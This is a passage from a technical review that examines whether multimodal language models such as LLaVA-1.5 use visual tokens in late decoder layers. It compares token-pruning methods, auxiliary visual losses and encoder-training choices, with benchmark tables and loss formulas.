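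Longer answers did not seem to get worse. LLaVA-Mini scored 36.6 on MM-Vet, compared with 30.5 for LLaVA-1.5. Only the instruction's tokens pass through the added layers, so the model apparently has to generate its answer from those tokens and the single compressed visual token. By contrast, InternVL2-76B's descriptions deteriorated badly when its generated words could not attend to the visual tokens. Training may allow a model to gather visual information before it starts writing instead of during, although MM-Vet does not require anything close to a full transcription.

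*HiDrop* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes visual tokens at both ends of the decoder. In its version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens enter at layer 9 of 32, shrink in number through the middle layers and are gone after layer 25. The model matched the original's performance with about 90% fewer visual tokens. In a more extreme training run, the number fell from 576 to one across the middle layers, and the model kept 99.6% of its GQA score. Layer 25 is just past the horizon near layer 24 that Wu, Wang and colleagues found for text-reading questions in the ordinary model, so the model has to adapt little during training to do without visual tokens in the late layers.

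### How document reading responds

General benchmarks are an easy test for these methods. TextVQA is also less demanding than it appears, because LLaVA's usual prompt includes OCR words. DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, is more informative. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores only about 21 on it, but Xing and colleagues also trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which scores 70 and uses up to 2,880 visual tokens. They varied the share of tokens the model keeps at each of the three reductions.

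| Share kept at each reduction | Most visual tokens in the last 8 of 32 layers | DocVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,880 | 70.0 | 64.2 |
| 60% | about 620 | 69.8 | 64.1 |
| 50% | 360 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| 40% | about 180 | 66.6 | 63.7 |

Even after training with fewer tokens, the model reads documents less well when it keeps very few of them, while its GQA score hardly changes. This loss cannot be attributed to the last eight layers, because the same setting also reduces the tokens in layers 9 to 24. In a version that accepts larger images, halving the tokens at each reduction did not hurt performance, and the DocVQA score rose from 74.3 to 75.0. That version still has up to about 650 visual tokens in its last eight layers. A few hundred late tokens may be enough for reading documents, whatever share of the total they represent.

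Unusually, Xing and colleagues also repeated a removal test after training. They measured TextVQA scores for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 and a version trained with PyramidDrop, keeping different shares of the visual tokens at layers 2, 8, 16 and 24 of 32. The PyramidDrop version scored higher throughout. They infer that it had learned to concentrate the important information in fewer tokens. It had also processed shrinking sets of tokens throughout its training, so the test disrupted it less. At layer 24 there was little room for improvement, because the ordinary model's score hardly depended on its visual tokens there.

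### A side path around the late layers

Liu and Wu redesigned LLaVA-1.5-7B to keep visual tokens out of layers 19 to 31, and trained only the new side layer. Those 13 layers process text alone, with their original weights. Average accuracy stayed close to the original, so the layers did not need retraining to work without visual tokens. In that respect, the experiment is more like an ordinary removal test than like PyramidDrop.

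Liu and Wu report that in the 13B version, the share of text attention going to the image in the final layer (layer 40 of 40) rose from 0.219 to 0.388. That layer's weights were frozen, so the increase must come from its inputs, namely the new layer's visual tokens and text that had gone many layers without access to the image. Liu and Wu instead describe the final layer as having learned to redistribute its attention.

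The gradient argument also applies to their design. If the visual tokens never rejoin the text, no path connects the loss to the new layer, so its gradient is exactly zero. Letting text attend to the visual tokens in only the final layer was enough to train the new layer. Allowing this in the last two, three or four layers made almost no difference, with average scores between 66.3 and 66.5 on six benchmarks. Late access to the image brought no benefit here, but all the benchmarks use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and none specifically tests reading text.

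### Why retraining does not reveal the original cause

Even if training can remove a model's reliance on late visual tokens, training did not necessarily determine how much the model relied on them to begin with. LLaVA-1.5's late layers may make little use of earlier tokens because the language model already worked that way, or because short-answer data discouraged those layers from attending to the image. In either case, removing their visual tokens would do little damage, and retraining could repair most of it.

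Removing late visual tokens can also have little effect on a model that wasn't trained for it. *V-CoLA* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all visual tokens after layer 24 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B lowered its MMBench score only from 85.6 to 85.2.

The retrained models show that late visual tokens are unnecessary for many general questions at LLaVA-1.5's level of performance. If a task required them, retraining could not restore the score. This limits how much of an ordinary model's depth profile can be attributed to the demands of these general questions. The evidence is weaker for charts and documents, because ChartQA scores recovered only partly and DocVQA scores fell under the heaviest reduction.

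Testing the recipe hypothesis requires the opposite intervention, which keeps visual tokens available in every layer and changes only the data. Hannan and colleagues fine-tuned in this way, but without a removal test afterwards, their results cannot show whether reliance on late-layer visual tokens changed.

Combining the two approaches would be more informative. One could train the same network on short-answer data and on data that require fine detail, each with and without visual tokens in the last third of the decoder. If short answers are why late visual tokens are dispensable, training without these tokens should lower scores on the same demanding test only slightly with the short-answer data and clearly more with the fine-detail data. The PyramidDrop results cover two recipes but cannot be used to test this explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 reads documents too poorly for its DocVQA scores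 to reveal a loss.

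## Adding direct supervision on visual tokens

The third part of the recipe hypothesis is that visual tokens become redundant because training applies no loss to them. Several groups have added such a loss, and accuracy usually rose. But their main experiments do not include a removal test, and a model can become more accurate without using its visual tokens in any later layers than before.

### Predicting the word in each patch

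In DV-SFT, Zhao and colleagues train the decoder to predict labels for visual tokens in the same way as it predicts text. They use images of text, where a token's label is the word printed in its patch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda \mathcal{L}_v, \qquad \mathcal{L}_v = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \log P(w_i \mid I_{\leq i})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the usual loss on the answer, $w_i$ is the label of visual token $i$, $I_{\leq i}$ is the image up to and including that token, and the sum covers the $m$ labelled tokens. The target also gives some weight to the other words in the image, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. Without this smoothing, DV-SFT was barely better than ordinary fine-tuning.

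The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, a text-only model to which they attached a vision encoder. The training data were questions about documents, infographics and text passages rendered as images. The encoder stayed frozen and the answers were short whether or not they added the extra loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss well.

Average accuracy rose only slightly over ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.3 to 0.6 points on benchmarks that matched the training data and by 0.1 to 1.0 points on others. Qwen3-1.7B, which had no earlier visual training, gained the most. Extensive training on text answers may already have taught the Qwen3-VL models most of what the labels could add, but the 8B model, with a DocVQA score above 96, also had little room to improve.

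The visual loss also needed a small weight, because much larger weights reduced accuracy. Before training, the 2B model's average loss was 24.30 on the visual labels and 0.98 on the answers. With $\lambda = 0.002$, the visual labels added only about 0.05 to the total loss.

Zhao and colleagues measured only accuracy and transcription errors, so their results do not show which layers use the visual tokens. The design also gives little reason to expect text tokens to use them in later layers. The loss applies to the visual tokens' last-layer outputs, which text tokens never attend to. It rewards a visual token for encoding the right word, whether or not any text token uses that information.

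### Directing attention to the relevant region

The KLAL loss of Esmaeilkhani and Latecki acts on attention itself. At each layer $\ell$, they take the attention from the last answer token to the visual tokens, rescale it to sum to 1 in each head, and average over the heads. The result is a distribution $Q^{(\ell)}$ over the image. The loss compares it with a target distribution $P$ concentrated on the relevant patches:

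$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLAL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i} P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose the target puts half its weight on each of two patches. A layer that gives each of them 0.25 contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while one that gives each 0.05 contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Because of the rescaling, KLAL trains how a layer distributes its attention within the image, but not how much attention the image gets in total. A layer that puts 2% of its attention on the image has the same loss as one that puts 20% there, if both distribute it the same way.

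In the original models, the amount of attention to visual tokens evidently does not track the strength of the training recipe, which is a problem for a simple version of the recipe hypothesis. Averaged across layers, the last answer token gives 10.93% of its attention to visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.33% in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL therefore gives them about a fifth as much attention, even though it has the much richer recipe and depends on its visual tokens until later layers in removal tests. These averages also reveal little about late layers. LLaVA-1.5's standard deviation of 12.66 points is larger than its mean, so a few layers must account for much of the total.

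Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned the 7B versions of both models with LoRA and a frozen encoder. The models had to count the intersections of two lines, decide whether a line connected two points, or give the coordinates of a red square in a grid or of an object in a photograph. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Answer loss only | Answer loss and KLAL |
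|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting intersections | LLaVA-1.5 | 27.9 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Tracing lines | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Locating a grid square | LLaVA-1.5 | 10.4 | 20.4 | 40.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Pointing in photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |

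On the two line tasks, KLAL's target distribution gives the model the location where the lines cross, which an answer such as "3" does not contain, so the extra labels could explain the gain. The two pointing tasks avoid this problem because the target patch comes from the same coordinates that the model has to write. Adding KLAL still doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the grid task, which is good evidence that the answer loss is an inefficient way to teach a model where to look. The test was small, though. Most of the reported grid percentages are multiples of 1/49, which suggests about 49 test images and a gain of ten correct answers.

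On RefCOCO, where Qwen2.5-VL already scored about 90, KLAL added only 0.6 to 0.8 points to ordinary fine-tuning.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki varied which of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers the loss covered and measured accuracy at counting intersections. Accuracy was 62.6 without KLAL, 63.0 when it supervised layers 13 to 16, 65.4 for the last layer alone, 68.7 for the "top 4 layers" and 70.2 for all layers. If "top" means last, supervising attention in the late layers produced most of the gain, and supervising the middle layers produced almost none. This fits the swapping experiments of Shi and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B located objects at layer 18.

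However, the gain may not come from the last layers' use of visual tokens, because a loss on those layers' attention also changes the weights of earlier layers. The same comparison in LLaVA-1.5 would be more informative, because it would show whether training can make a largely unused part of the decoder useful.

After training with KLAL, patches containing an intersection received more attention than the average visual token. They had not done so before fine-tuning or after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers report one ratio per model, so the result does not show where in the decoder the change occurred.

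### Aligning features inside the decoder

A third kind of loss acts on the content of the visual tokens. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose VIRAL, which trains the visual tokens at one decoder layer to match the features of a separate vision model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VRA}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(P_\pi(h_i^{(\ell)}),\, y_i\right)$$

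Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is visual token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $P_\pi$ is a small trainable network, and $y_i$ is the target feature for the same patch. The target usually comes from DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. The researchers used LLaVA-1.5's own instruction data and trained the decoder with LoRA.

The loss was tried at every fourth layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. CV-Bench here tests counting and spatial relations, and MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse.

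| Aligned layer (of 32) | CV-Bench | MMVP | What's Up | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 28.2 | 40.1 | 1,650 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 30.7 | 45.1 | 1,720 |
| 8 | 58.3 | 27.7 | 48.3 | 1,663 |
| 12 | 57.8 | 28.6 | 48.2 | 1,649 |
| 16 | 59.7 | 33.3 | 48.6 | 1,695 |
| 20 | 55.2 | 27.4 | 48.0 | 1,706 |
| 24 | 55.8 | 27.5 | 48.0 | 1,741 |
| 28 | 54.9 | 27.2 | 47.8 | 1,756 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 1,679 |

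Yoon and colleagues conclude that layer 16 is the best layer to align. On CV-Bench and MMVP, aligning any tested layer from 20 onward gave worse results than no alignment, but the MME score was highest with the alignment loss at layer 28.

The last row matters most for the recipe hypothesis. No text token can attend to the visual states after layer 32, yet aligning them raised the What's Up score by 7.5 points, almost as much as aligning layer 16. The loss must have helped by changing weights and states earlier in the decoder. So a gain from supervising late visual tokens is not evidence that the model has started to use them.

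Aligning layers 14 to 18 together lowered the CV-Bench score to 49.6, well below the model without the loss, so more supervision was not always better. This result would be surprising if too little training signal were the only problem with visual tokens.

Part of the gain also comes from new information in the target features. When the researchers used features from LLaVA-1.5's own CLIP encoder as the target instead of DINOv2 features, the CV-Bench score was almost the same, at 59.5, but the MMVP score rose only to 29.3. This suggests that preserving the information CLIP had already supplied was enough for the CV-Bench gain, but most of the MMVP gain depended on information from DINOv2.

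Yoon and colleagues found that in the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens' similarity to CLIP's features dropped sharply after the early layers and stayed low, apart from a slight recovery in the middle. Aligning layer 16 with CLIP increased the similarity. With DINOv2 as the target, the text tokens' attention to the image became more concentrated, most clearly around the aligned layer.

They also shuffled the visual tokens before they entered the decoder. On 788 CV-Bench questions, the ordinary model then gave 26 fewer correct answers and the aligned model 54 fewer. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder, the drops were 21 for the ordinary model and 83 for the aligned one, which left both with 353 correct answers. The aligned models evidently make more use of the image's spatial arrangement. But the shuffle affects every layer, so they could be making that extra use of it entirely in the early and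 middle layers.

*Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a similar loss, PRe, but its target is the visual token's own state before the first decoder layer. With LLaVA-1.5's data, Vicuna-7B and a frozen CLIP encoder, PRe raised GQA from 62.0 to 62.7 and MMStar from 30.3 to 34.6. It also improved scores on most benchmarks in models with trainable encoders, so its benefit does not depend on freezing the encoder.

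To see what happens to the visual tokens without PRe, Wang and colleagues averaged them at each layer and trained a linear classifier to recognise objects or bird species from the averages. The classifier's accuracy dropped in the middle layers. It also fell steadily during pretraining as the GQA score rose. PRe improved classification at every layer and made patches of different objects easier to tell apart.

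This decline does not match the pattern across layers in removal tests. The visual tokens were worst for classification in the middle of the decoder, where the text takes much of its information from them. A visual token can evidently become less useful to a simple classifier while remaining useful to the text, so better classification after PRe does not imply that the text uses visual tokens in later layers.

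Wang and colleagues suggest that deep layers learn to "mute" visual tokens so that they don't interfere with text generation. Their evidence is that the tokens in those layers decode to common, uninformative items such as full stops and line breaks. This explanation cannot hold for the last layer's output, because ordinary training leaves that output unused at the visual positions. It also seems to conflict with the observation behind DV-SFT that visual tokens decode to words describing their patches. But Zhao and colleagues removed punctuation and meaningless characters from their example, so the informative words may rank below the uninformative ones.

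### Reconstructing the image

*Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* presents ROSS, which requires the visual tokens to retain enough detail to reconstruct the image. A separate, frozen network compresses the image into a set of vectors $z_0$. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to obtain $z_t$, and a small network $J_\pi$ has to identify the noise with the help of the decoder's final visual states $h_v$:

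$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert J_\pi(z_t;\, h_v,\, t) - \epsilon\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This task becomes easier as the visual states preserve the image better. ROSS raised the MMVP score from 28.0 to 36.0 and the ChartQA score from 32.9 to 39.8 with Vicuna-7B and CLIP, trained on LLaVA's 558,000 caption pairs and 737,000 instruction examples from the Cambrian dataset. The score on MMBench, a general benchmark, changed little, from 67.0 to 67.6.

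The last token's average attention to each visual token also rose, from 0.000203 to 0.000236. With 576 visual tokens, that is about 11.7% of its total attention before and 13.6% after. The paper does not break this figure down by layer, so the increase could be in any part of the decoder.

ROSS gave smaller gains when Yoon and colleagues trained it on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. Its MMVP score rose from 28.2 to 29.7, but its CV-Bench score fell from 56.8 to 54.2. Moving the loss from the final layer to layer 16 of 32 raised the scores to 31.4 and 56.1. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) also retrained ROSS with LLaVA-1.5's encoder and language model. It argues that encoding more visual information may not make a model more robust when test data differ from training data.

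### Keeping visual tokens distinct

LaVer, the method in *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, targets the growing similarity of visual tokens with depth. It hides some of the visual tokens and trains the decoder to predict the outputs that a slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, produces from the whole image. On its own, this loss lowered average accuracy from 55.7 to 53.8, because the model could satisfy it by making all visual tokens alike. LaVer therefore adds a penalty:

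$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGA}} = \left\lVert \max\left(0,\; G(\tilde Z) - G(\hat Z)\right)\right\rVert_F^2$$

$G$ is the matrix of cosine similarities between all pairs of visual tokens, computed separately for the model's outputs $\tilde Z$ and the teacher's outputs $\hat Z$. The penalty applies only where two tokens are more similar in the model's outputs than in the teacher's.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied LaVer to 800,000 examples in the second of three training stages. Across 17 benchmarks, the average rose from 55.7 to 57.9 with SigLIP 2 and from 50.6 to 53.2 with CLIP. LaVer also lets visual tokens attend to one another in both directions and gives them two-dimensional positions. These two changes alone, without the visual loss, raised the averages to 56.4 and 52.0, so the loss accounts for about two thirds of the gain with SigLIP 2 and about half with CLIP.

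The study's supplement contains the most relevant layer-wise comparison of attention. It plots attention to the visual tokens across the decoder's 28 layers with and without LaVer, for three frozen encoders. LaVer increased this attention, made the visual tokens less alike and kept them closer to the encoder's features. These results would be expected if weak supervision had limited the use of visual tokens. However, the changes to attention and positions may also have contributed, and greater attention does not establish that answers depend on that attention. According to the supplement, visual information is also underused at all layers, which would be a more general problem than redundancy in the late layers.

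The benchmark gains persisted after a final stage of ordinary instruction tuning on another 800,000 examples. If this text-only supervision actively erased visual information that the answers did not need, this stage might have undone the gains.

### Whether weak supervision causes late redundancy

These experiments show that extra visual supervision often helps, and KLAL's pointing results show that training with the answer loss alone can be inefficient. They are much weaker evidence that text-only supervision makes late visual tokens redundant. Extra supervision can help even if text-only supervision didn't cause the redundancy, and several of these losses add information from annotations or another vision model.

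VIRAL works best at layer 16 of 32, about where Wu and colleagues placed LLaVA-1.5-7B's information horizon for general questions. It may improve the information that text tokens collect before the horizon, which would leave the horizon where it is. It may instead lead later layers to keep using the visual tokens, which would move the horizon later.

Yoon and colleagues expect pruning to be less beneficial after alignment because each visual token becomes more useful. That prediction favours the hypothesis, but they did not test it. A removal test could check it by comparing the models with and without VIRAL, using only questions that both normally answer correctly.

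DeepSeek-OCR and InternVL3 also seem to depend on their visual tokens until late in the decoder, although their developers describe no loss on those tokens. The lack of such a loss therefore does not by itself make visual tokens redundant halfway through the decoder, but it could contribute when training is as short and the training answers are as undemanding as in LLaVA-1.5.

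## Training runs that vary the vision encoder and the data mix

Researchers can test the other two suspected causes, a frozen encoder and undemanding data, by training models that differ in only one of them. Several groups have made such comparisons, but none then ran a removal test at every layer. In the most relevant comparisons, two groups measured only the whole model's accuracy or loss. Some of the other runs have layer-by-layer measurements, but these record how visual tokens change or what text they resemble, not how much the answers depend on them.

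### Freezing or training the encoder

*Cambrian-1* (2024), which introduced a family of open models, reported that unfreezing the vision encoder helped on most benchmarks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Qwen2VL*, made the same comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model that joins a SigLIP encoder to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They pretrained it on captions with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuned it twice on LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples, once with the encoder still frozen and once with it trained.

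| Benchmark | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 80.1 | 82.3 | +2.2 |
| SEED-Bench | 68.7 | 69.7 | +1.0 |
| MathVista | 28.6 | 29.3 | +0.7 |
| TextVQA | 57.0 | 57.6 | +0.6 |
| AI2D | 56.8 | 57.4 | +0.6 |
| MMStar | 41.3 | 41.4 | +0.1 |
| MMBench | 77.3 | 76.5 | −0.8 |
| MMMU | 38.0 | 36.1 | −1.9 |
| Average | 56.0 | 56.3 | +0.3 |

The drop on MMMU may be partly chance, because it is only about 17 of the 900 validation questions and each setting had only one run. MMMU is also a poor measure of vision, as the FastV results suggested.

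If freezing the encoder mainly caused a loss of fine detail, unfreezing it should have raised the TextVQA score the most, but that score rose only 0.6 points. However, one pass through data with few examples of text in images may not be enough for an encoder to learn to read better.

A much longer run produced a clearer difference. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pretrained an encoder with MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP's image-caption matching, and attached it to a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder that they trained from scratch. Updating the encoder along with the decoder gave an average score of 47.5 on 16 visual benchmarks, compared with 45.5 when the encoder stayed frozen. The gain was largest on text and charts (36.6 to 40.3) and almost absent on knowledge questions (40.0 to 40.3), as one would expect if a frozen encoder leaves out detail. Both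 runs used the same total computation, which slightly favours the frozen encoder because it needs no backward pass and so can train the decoder on more examples.

The encoder's learning rate also matters. In a shorter pair of runs, Brown and colleagues trained the MetaCLIP encoder at the full learning rate in one and a tenth of it in the other. The average scores were almost equal (43.2 and 43.1), but the slower rate lowered the score on text and charts from 36.6 to 32.9. LLaVA-NeXT's encoder was also trained at the slower rate, so Yu and Lee's comparison of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT is weaker evidence about encoder training.

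Neither group compared its frozen and trained versions layer by layer, so it is unclear from these results whether DeepSeek-OCR's retrained encoder contributes to the model's use of visual tokens in late layers.

### How much a model takes from the image

Accuracy combines what a model gets from the image with what it can guess from the question. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separate the two by measuring the loss on the same text under three conditions. The model receives the real image, the same image with its 32 by 32 pixel squares shuffled, or a plain grey image of the same size. The increase in loss from the real image to the grey one is the visual information gain (VIG), which splits into two parts:

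$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{grey}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{grey}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}}\right)}_{\text{global}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}\right)}_{\text{layout}}$$

Shuffling the squares preserves global information, which includes colours, textures and the small shapes inside each square. Layout information depends on how the squares are arranged. Most reading relies on it, because a word is unreadable when its letters are out of order. Gains are measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of the loss. A gain of 0.70 nats means that the image roughly doubles the probability of the correct token, on a geometric average ($e^{0.70} \approx 2.0$).

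The grey image keeps the number and positions of the visual tokens the same, which avoids one of the disturbances in removal tests. The models had not trained on grey images, so Ge and colleagues also substituted the image from a different example of the same type. On document images, this raised the loss by 0.89 nats in their model with an encoder, compared with 0.82 for the grey image, so the result does not depend much on the substitute.

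The researchers trained small decoders, with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, on up to 40 billion tokens, half of them from text without images. Most of the decoders had no vision encoder and received pixel patches through a single linear layer. For comparison, they added a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder to the 323-million-parameter decoder and kept the data and batch size the same. The table gives the information gain for this decoder with and without the encoder, in nats per text token.

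| Image type | Global, no encoder | Global, frozen encoder | Layout, no encoder | Layout, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.453 | 0.756 | 0.229 | 0.733 |
| Charts | 0.218 | 0.443 | 0.475 | 0.828 |
| General questions | 0.216 | 0.445 | 0.069 | 0.162 |
| Documents (OCR) | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.698 |
| Science and maths figures | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.025 | 0.176 |
| Screenshots | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.702 |

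On documents, the frozen encoder raised layout information from 0.06 to 0.70 nats. It lowered the loss on real documents from 1.52 to 0.92, but the loss on shuffled documents was nearly the same without it (1.58) as with it (1.62), so its advantage came from the arrangement of the page.

The accuracy results support this interpretation. Replacing the grey image with the real one raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but only from 66.2% to 69.6% without it.

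### What this implies about freezing and OCR data

Ge and colleagues also measured layout information in released models on the same documents. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B had between 0.65 and 0.70 nats, about the same as the small decoder with a frozen encoder, while LLaVA-1.5-7B had 0.19. A frozen encoder can evidently supply enough detail for reading, so freezing alone cannot explain why LLaVA-1.5 gets so little from a page of text.

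The choice of encoder might explain it. LLaVA-1.5 uses an older CLIP model and shrinks every image to a small square, which probably makes much of the text on a full page illegible. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion image-text examples, and Ge and colleagues kept each image's proportions.

Another possible explanation is the length of training. The decoder with a frozen encoder had only 0.10 nats of layout information on documents after 1 billion training tokens and 0.23 after 2 billion, when it had processed roughly 750 million visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5, which had 0.19 nats, processed about 680 million visual tokens over its two training stages. The similarity may be a coincidence, since LLaVA-1.5 starts from a much larger, pretrained decoder. But it suggests that a decoder may need more image training than LLaVA-1.5 received to make full use of a frozen encoder's features.

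The figure for LLaVA-1.5 also warrants some caution because the scored text includes questions, which the model never learned to predict from images. In the model with the frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, about a third of the gain on documents came from question tokens.

To test the effect of more OCR data, Ge and colleagues gave a 158-million-parameter decoder with no encoder 1.9 times the usual amount of OCR text per training token. After 20 billion tokens, its layout information on documents was 0.043 nats, compared with 0.041 and 0.039 in two runs with the ordinary mixture. Roughly doubling the share of captions raised layout information on captioned photographs to 0.325 nats, from 0.193 and 0.166. More data helped on photographs, where the decoder was already extracting some layout information, but not on documents, where it was extracting very little.

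This is evidence against the idea that adding OCR examples automatically makes a model read better, but it is weak evidence about LLaVA-1.5 because the decoder was tiny and had no encoder. The extra training also repeated the same documents about twice as often, so it did not test a wider variety of pages. A more relevant experiment would double the OCR data for the decoder with the frozen encoder, which already had features the decoder could learn to use.

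A pretrained encoder is also not necessary for reading. Layout information on documents rose from 0.27 to 0.72 nats over the released training stages of Mono-InternVL-2B, which has no separate encoder. The model started from a pretrained language model and trained on several hundred million or more image-text examples, compared with 19.8 million in Ge and colleagues' runs. Its stages differ in both their data and which weights they train, so it is unclear which change caused the increase.

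Batch size also changed how a decoder used images. Ge and colleagues trained the 158-million-parameter decoder on the same data, for the same number of tokens, in batches of 128 or 512 sequences. The final losses on image-text data were almost identical, at 1.432 and 1.433, but the model trained with the larger batches took less layout information from every type of image. On captioned photographs, it took 0.20 nats instead of 0.27.

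### Why total use of the image is not a depth profile

VIG compares outputs after the whole decoder has run, so it cannot locate the layers that use the image. Let $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ be the loss when text tokens can attend to the visual tokens only in the first $\ell$ of $n$ layers. The total benefit from the visual tokens is then

$$\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_n = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\ell-1} - \mathcal{L}_{\ell}\right)$$

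The left side is close to the total VIG, although Ge and colleagues replace the image, whereas a removal test would delete its tokens. The sequence of terms on the right is a depth profile. Two 28-layer models could have the same VIG of 0.70 nats even if one gained all of it by layer 12 and the other gained half of it after layer 20.

The low total for LLaVA-1.5 supports the earlier objection that a model that extracts little information from a document has little performance to lose when its visual tokens are removed.

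Ge and colleagues also point out that a model that has learned to rely on images predicts worse without them. When a grey image replaced the document, the loss was 1.75 with the frozen encoder and 1.62 without an encoder. Removal tests are ambiguous in the same way, because a larger drop can mean either that the model extracts more from the image or that it has become worse at guessing without it.

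One could extend their method to individual layers by running the model on the real image up to a given layer, then replacing the visual states in later layers with those from a run on the shuffled image. The number of tokens would stay the same, and the resulting increase in loss would show how much layout information still passes from the visual tokens to the text after that layer.

### Recipes compared at equal computation

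Brown and colleagues come closer to a comparison by layer. They separate three features that a conventional vision encoder combines: pretraining on images, weights that only visual tokens use, and a position before the decoder. They trained every model entirely from scratch on the same data and compared them at equal "lifetime compute", which counts all training before the final instruction tuning, including the encoder's pretraining. The loss covered only text tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5.

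Pretraining the encoder separately brought little benefit. With a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder, an encoder trained from scratch alongside it averaged 49.0 on the visual benchmarks, while encoders pretrained in four different ways and then updated averaged 47.2 to 49.3.

Brown and colleagues trained the 400 million weights of their new encoder with the text loss alone, and it reached roughly the level of the best pretrained encoder. This is some evidence against the argument that a loss on text alone gives visual tokens too weak a training signal. A weak signal may still be a problem in training as short as LLaVA-1.5's. In Ge and colleagues' runs, an encoder with SigLIP 2's design but random initial weights had no advantage over the linear layer after 8 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues' new encoder was clearly ahead of the version without one at the shortest budget where they compared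 recipes with this decoder, equivalent to about 56 billion text tokens. The difference in training length could explain the apparent conflict, though the model sizes and data also differed.

Reserving weights for visual tokens raised the average score. In a shorter comparison, the model with a new encoder of 400 million weights averaged 44.4, and the model without one averaged 39.0. Adding the same number of weights to the shared decoder, by making it wider or deeper, left the average between 38.6 and 38.8.

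### Vision-only weights in early and late layers

Brown and colleagues then moved the encoder's weights into the decoder itself. In selected layers, they added a second feed-forward network that only visual tokens use:

$$h_i' = h_i + F(N(h_i)) + m_i\,\Delta F(N(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the state of token $i$, $N$ is a normalisation step, $F$ is the ordinary network shared by all tokens and $\Delta F$ is the added one. The switch $m_i$ is 1 for visual tokens and 0 for text. Every version with added weights had about 400 million extra weights, and all versions used the same total computation. The decoder has 28 layers.

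| Location of the vision-only weights | Average score | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder before the decoder | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| No vision-only weights | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Layers 1–8 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Eight layers spread across the decoder | 37.6 | 28.1 |
| All 28 layers, with narrower networks | 39.4 | 31.3 |
| Layers 21–28 | 35.1 | 23.3 |

The added weights were as useful as a separate encoder in the first eight layers, but not in the last eight. Putting them late did not help even with text and charts, where one might expect more visual processing to help.

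The late version had a small disadvantage because one eighth of its added weights could not be trained. No text token can attend to the output of the added network in layer 28, so that network receives no gradient. The extra computation also meant that the late version trained on fewer examples than the model without vision-only weights, which may be why it scored lower than that model. But the early version required the same extra computation and gained six points.

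The experiment tested updates to visual tokens in late layers. Text tokens could attend to visual tokens at every layer in all six versions, so the results do not show that late attention to the image is useless. The results fit what Ghosh and colleagues found, which is that outdated visual states worked almost as well as current ones in the later layers. Ghosh and colleagues studied finished models, whose training might have discouraged late updates. Brown and colleagues gave the late layers extra capacity from the start of training, and the extra capacity still did not help. Updating visual tokens in late layers therefore seems to be of little use under other recipes as well as LLaVA-1.5's.

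In a related experiment, Brown and colleagues started from a pretrained language model and gave visual tokens their own copies of the decoder's layers, including the weights that produce the keys and values that text attends to. Copying the first eight layers gave an average of 48.5, while copying all 28 gave 43.3. Separate weights in the later layers therefore lowered the average in this setting, even though they could change those keys and values. But copying all 28 layers left 3.5 times as many vision-only weights to train, so the drop may partly reflect incomplete training.

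### Layer-by-layer measurements of the same decoder

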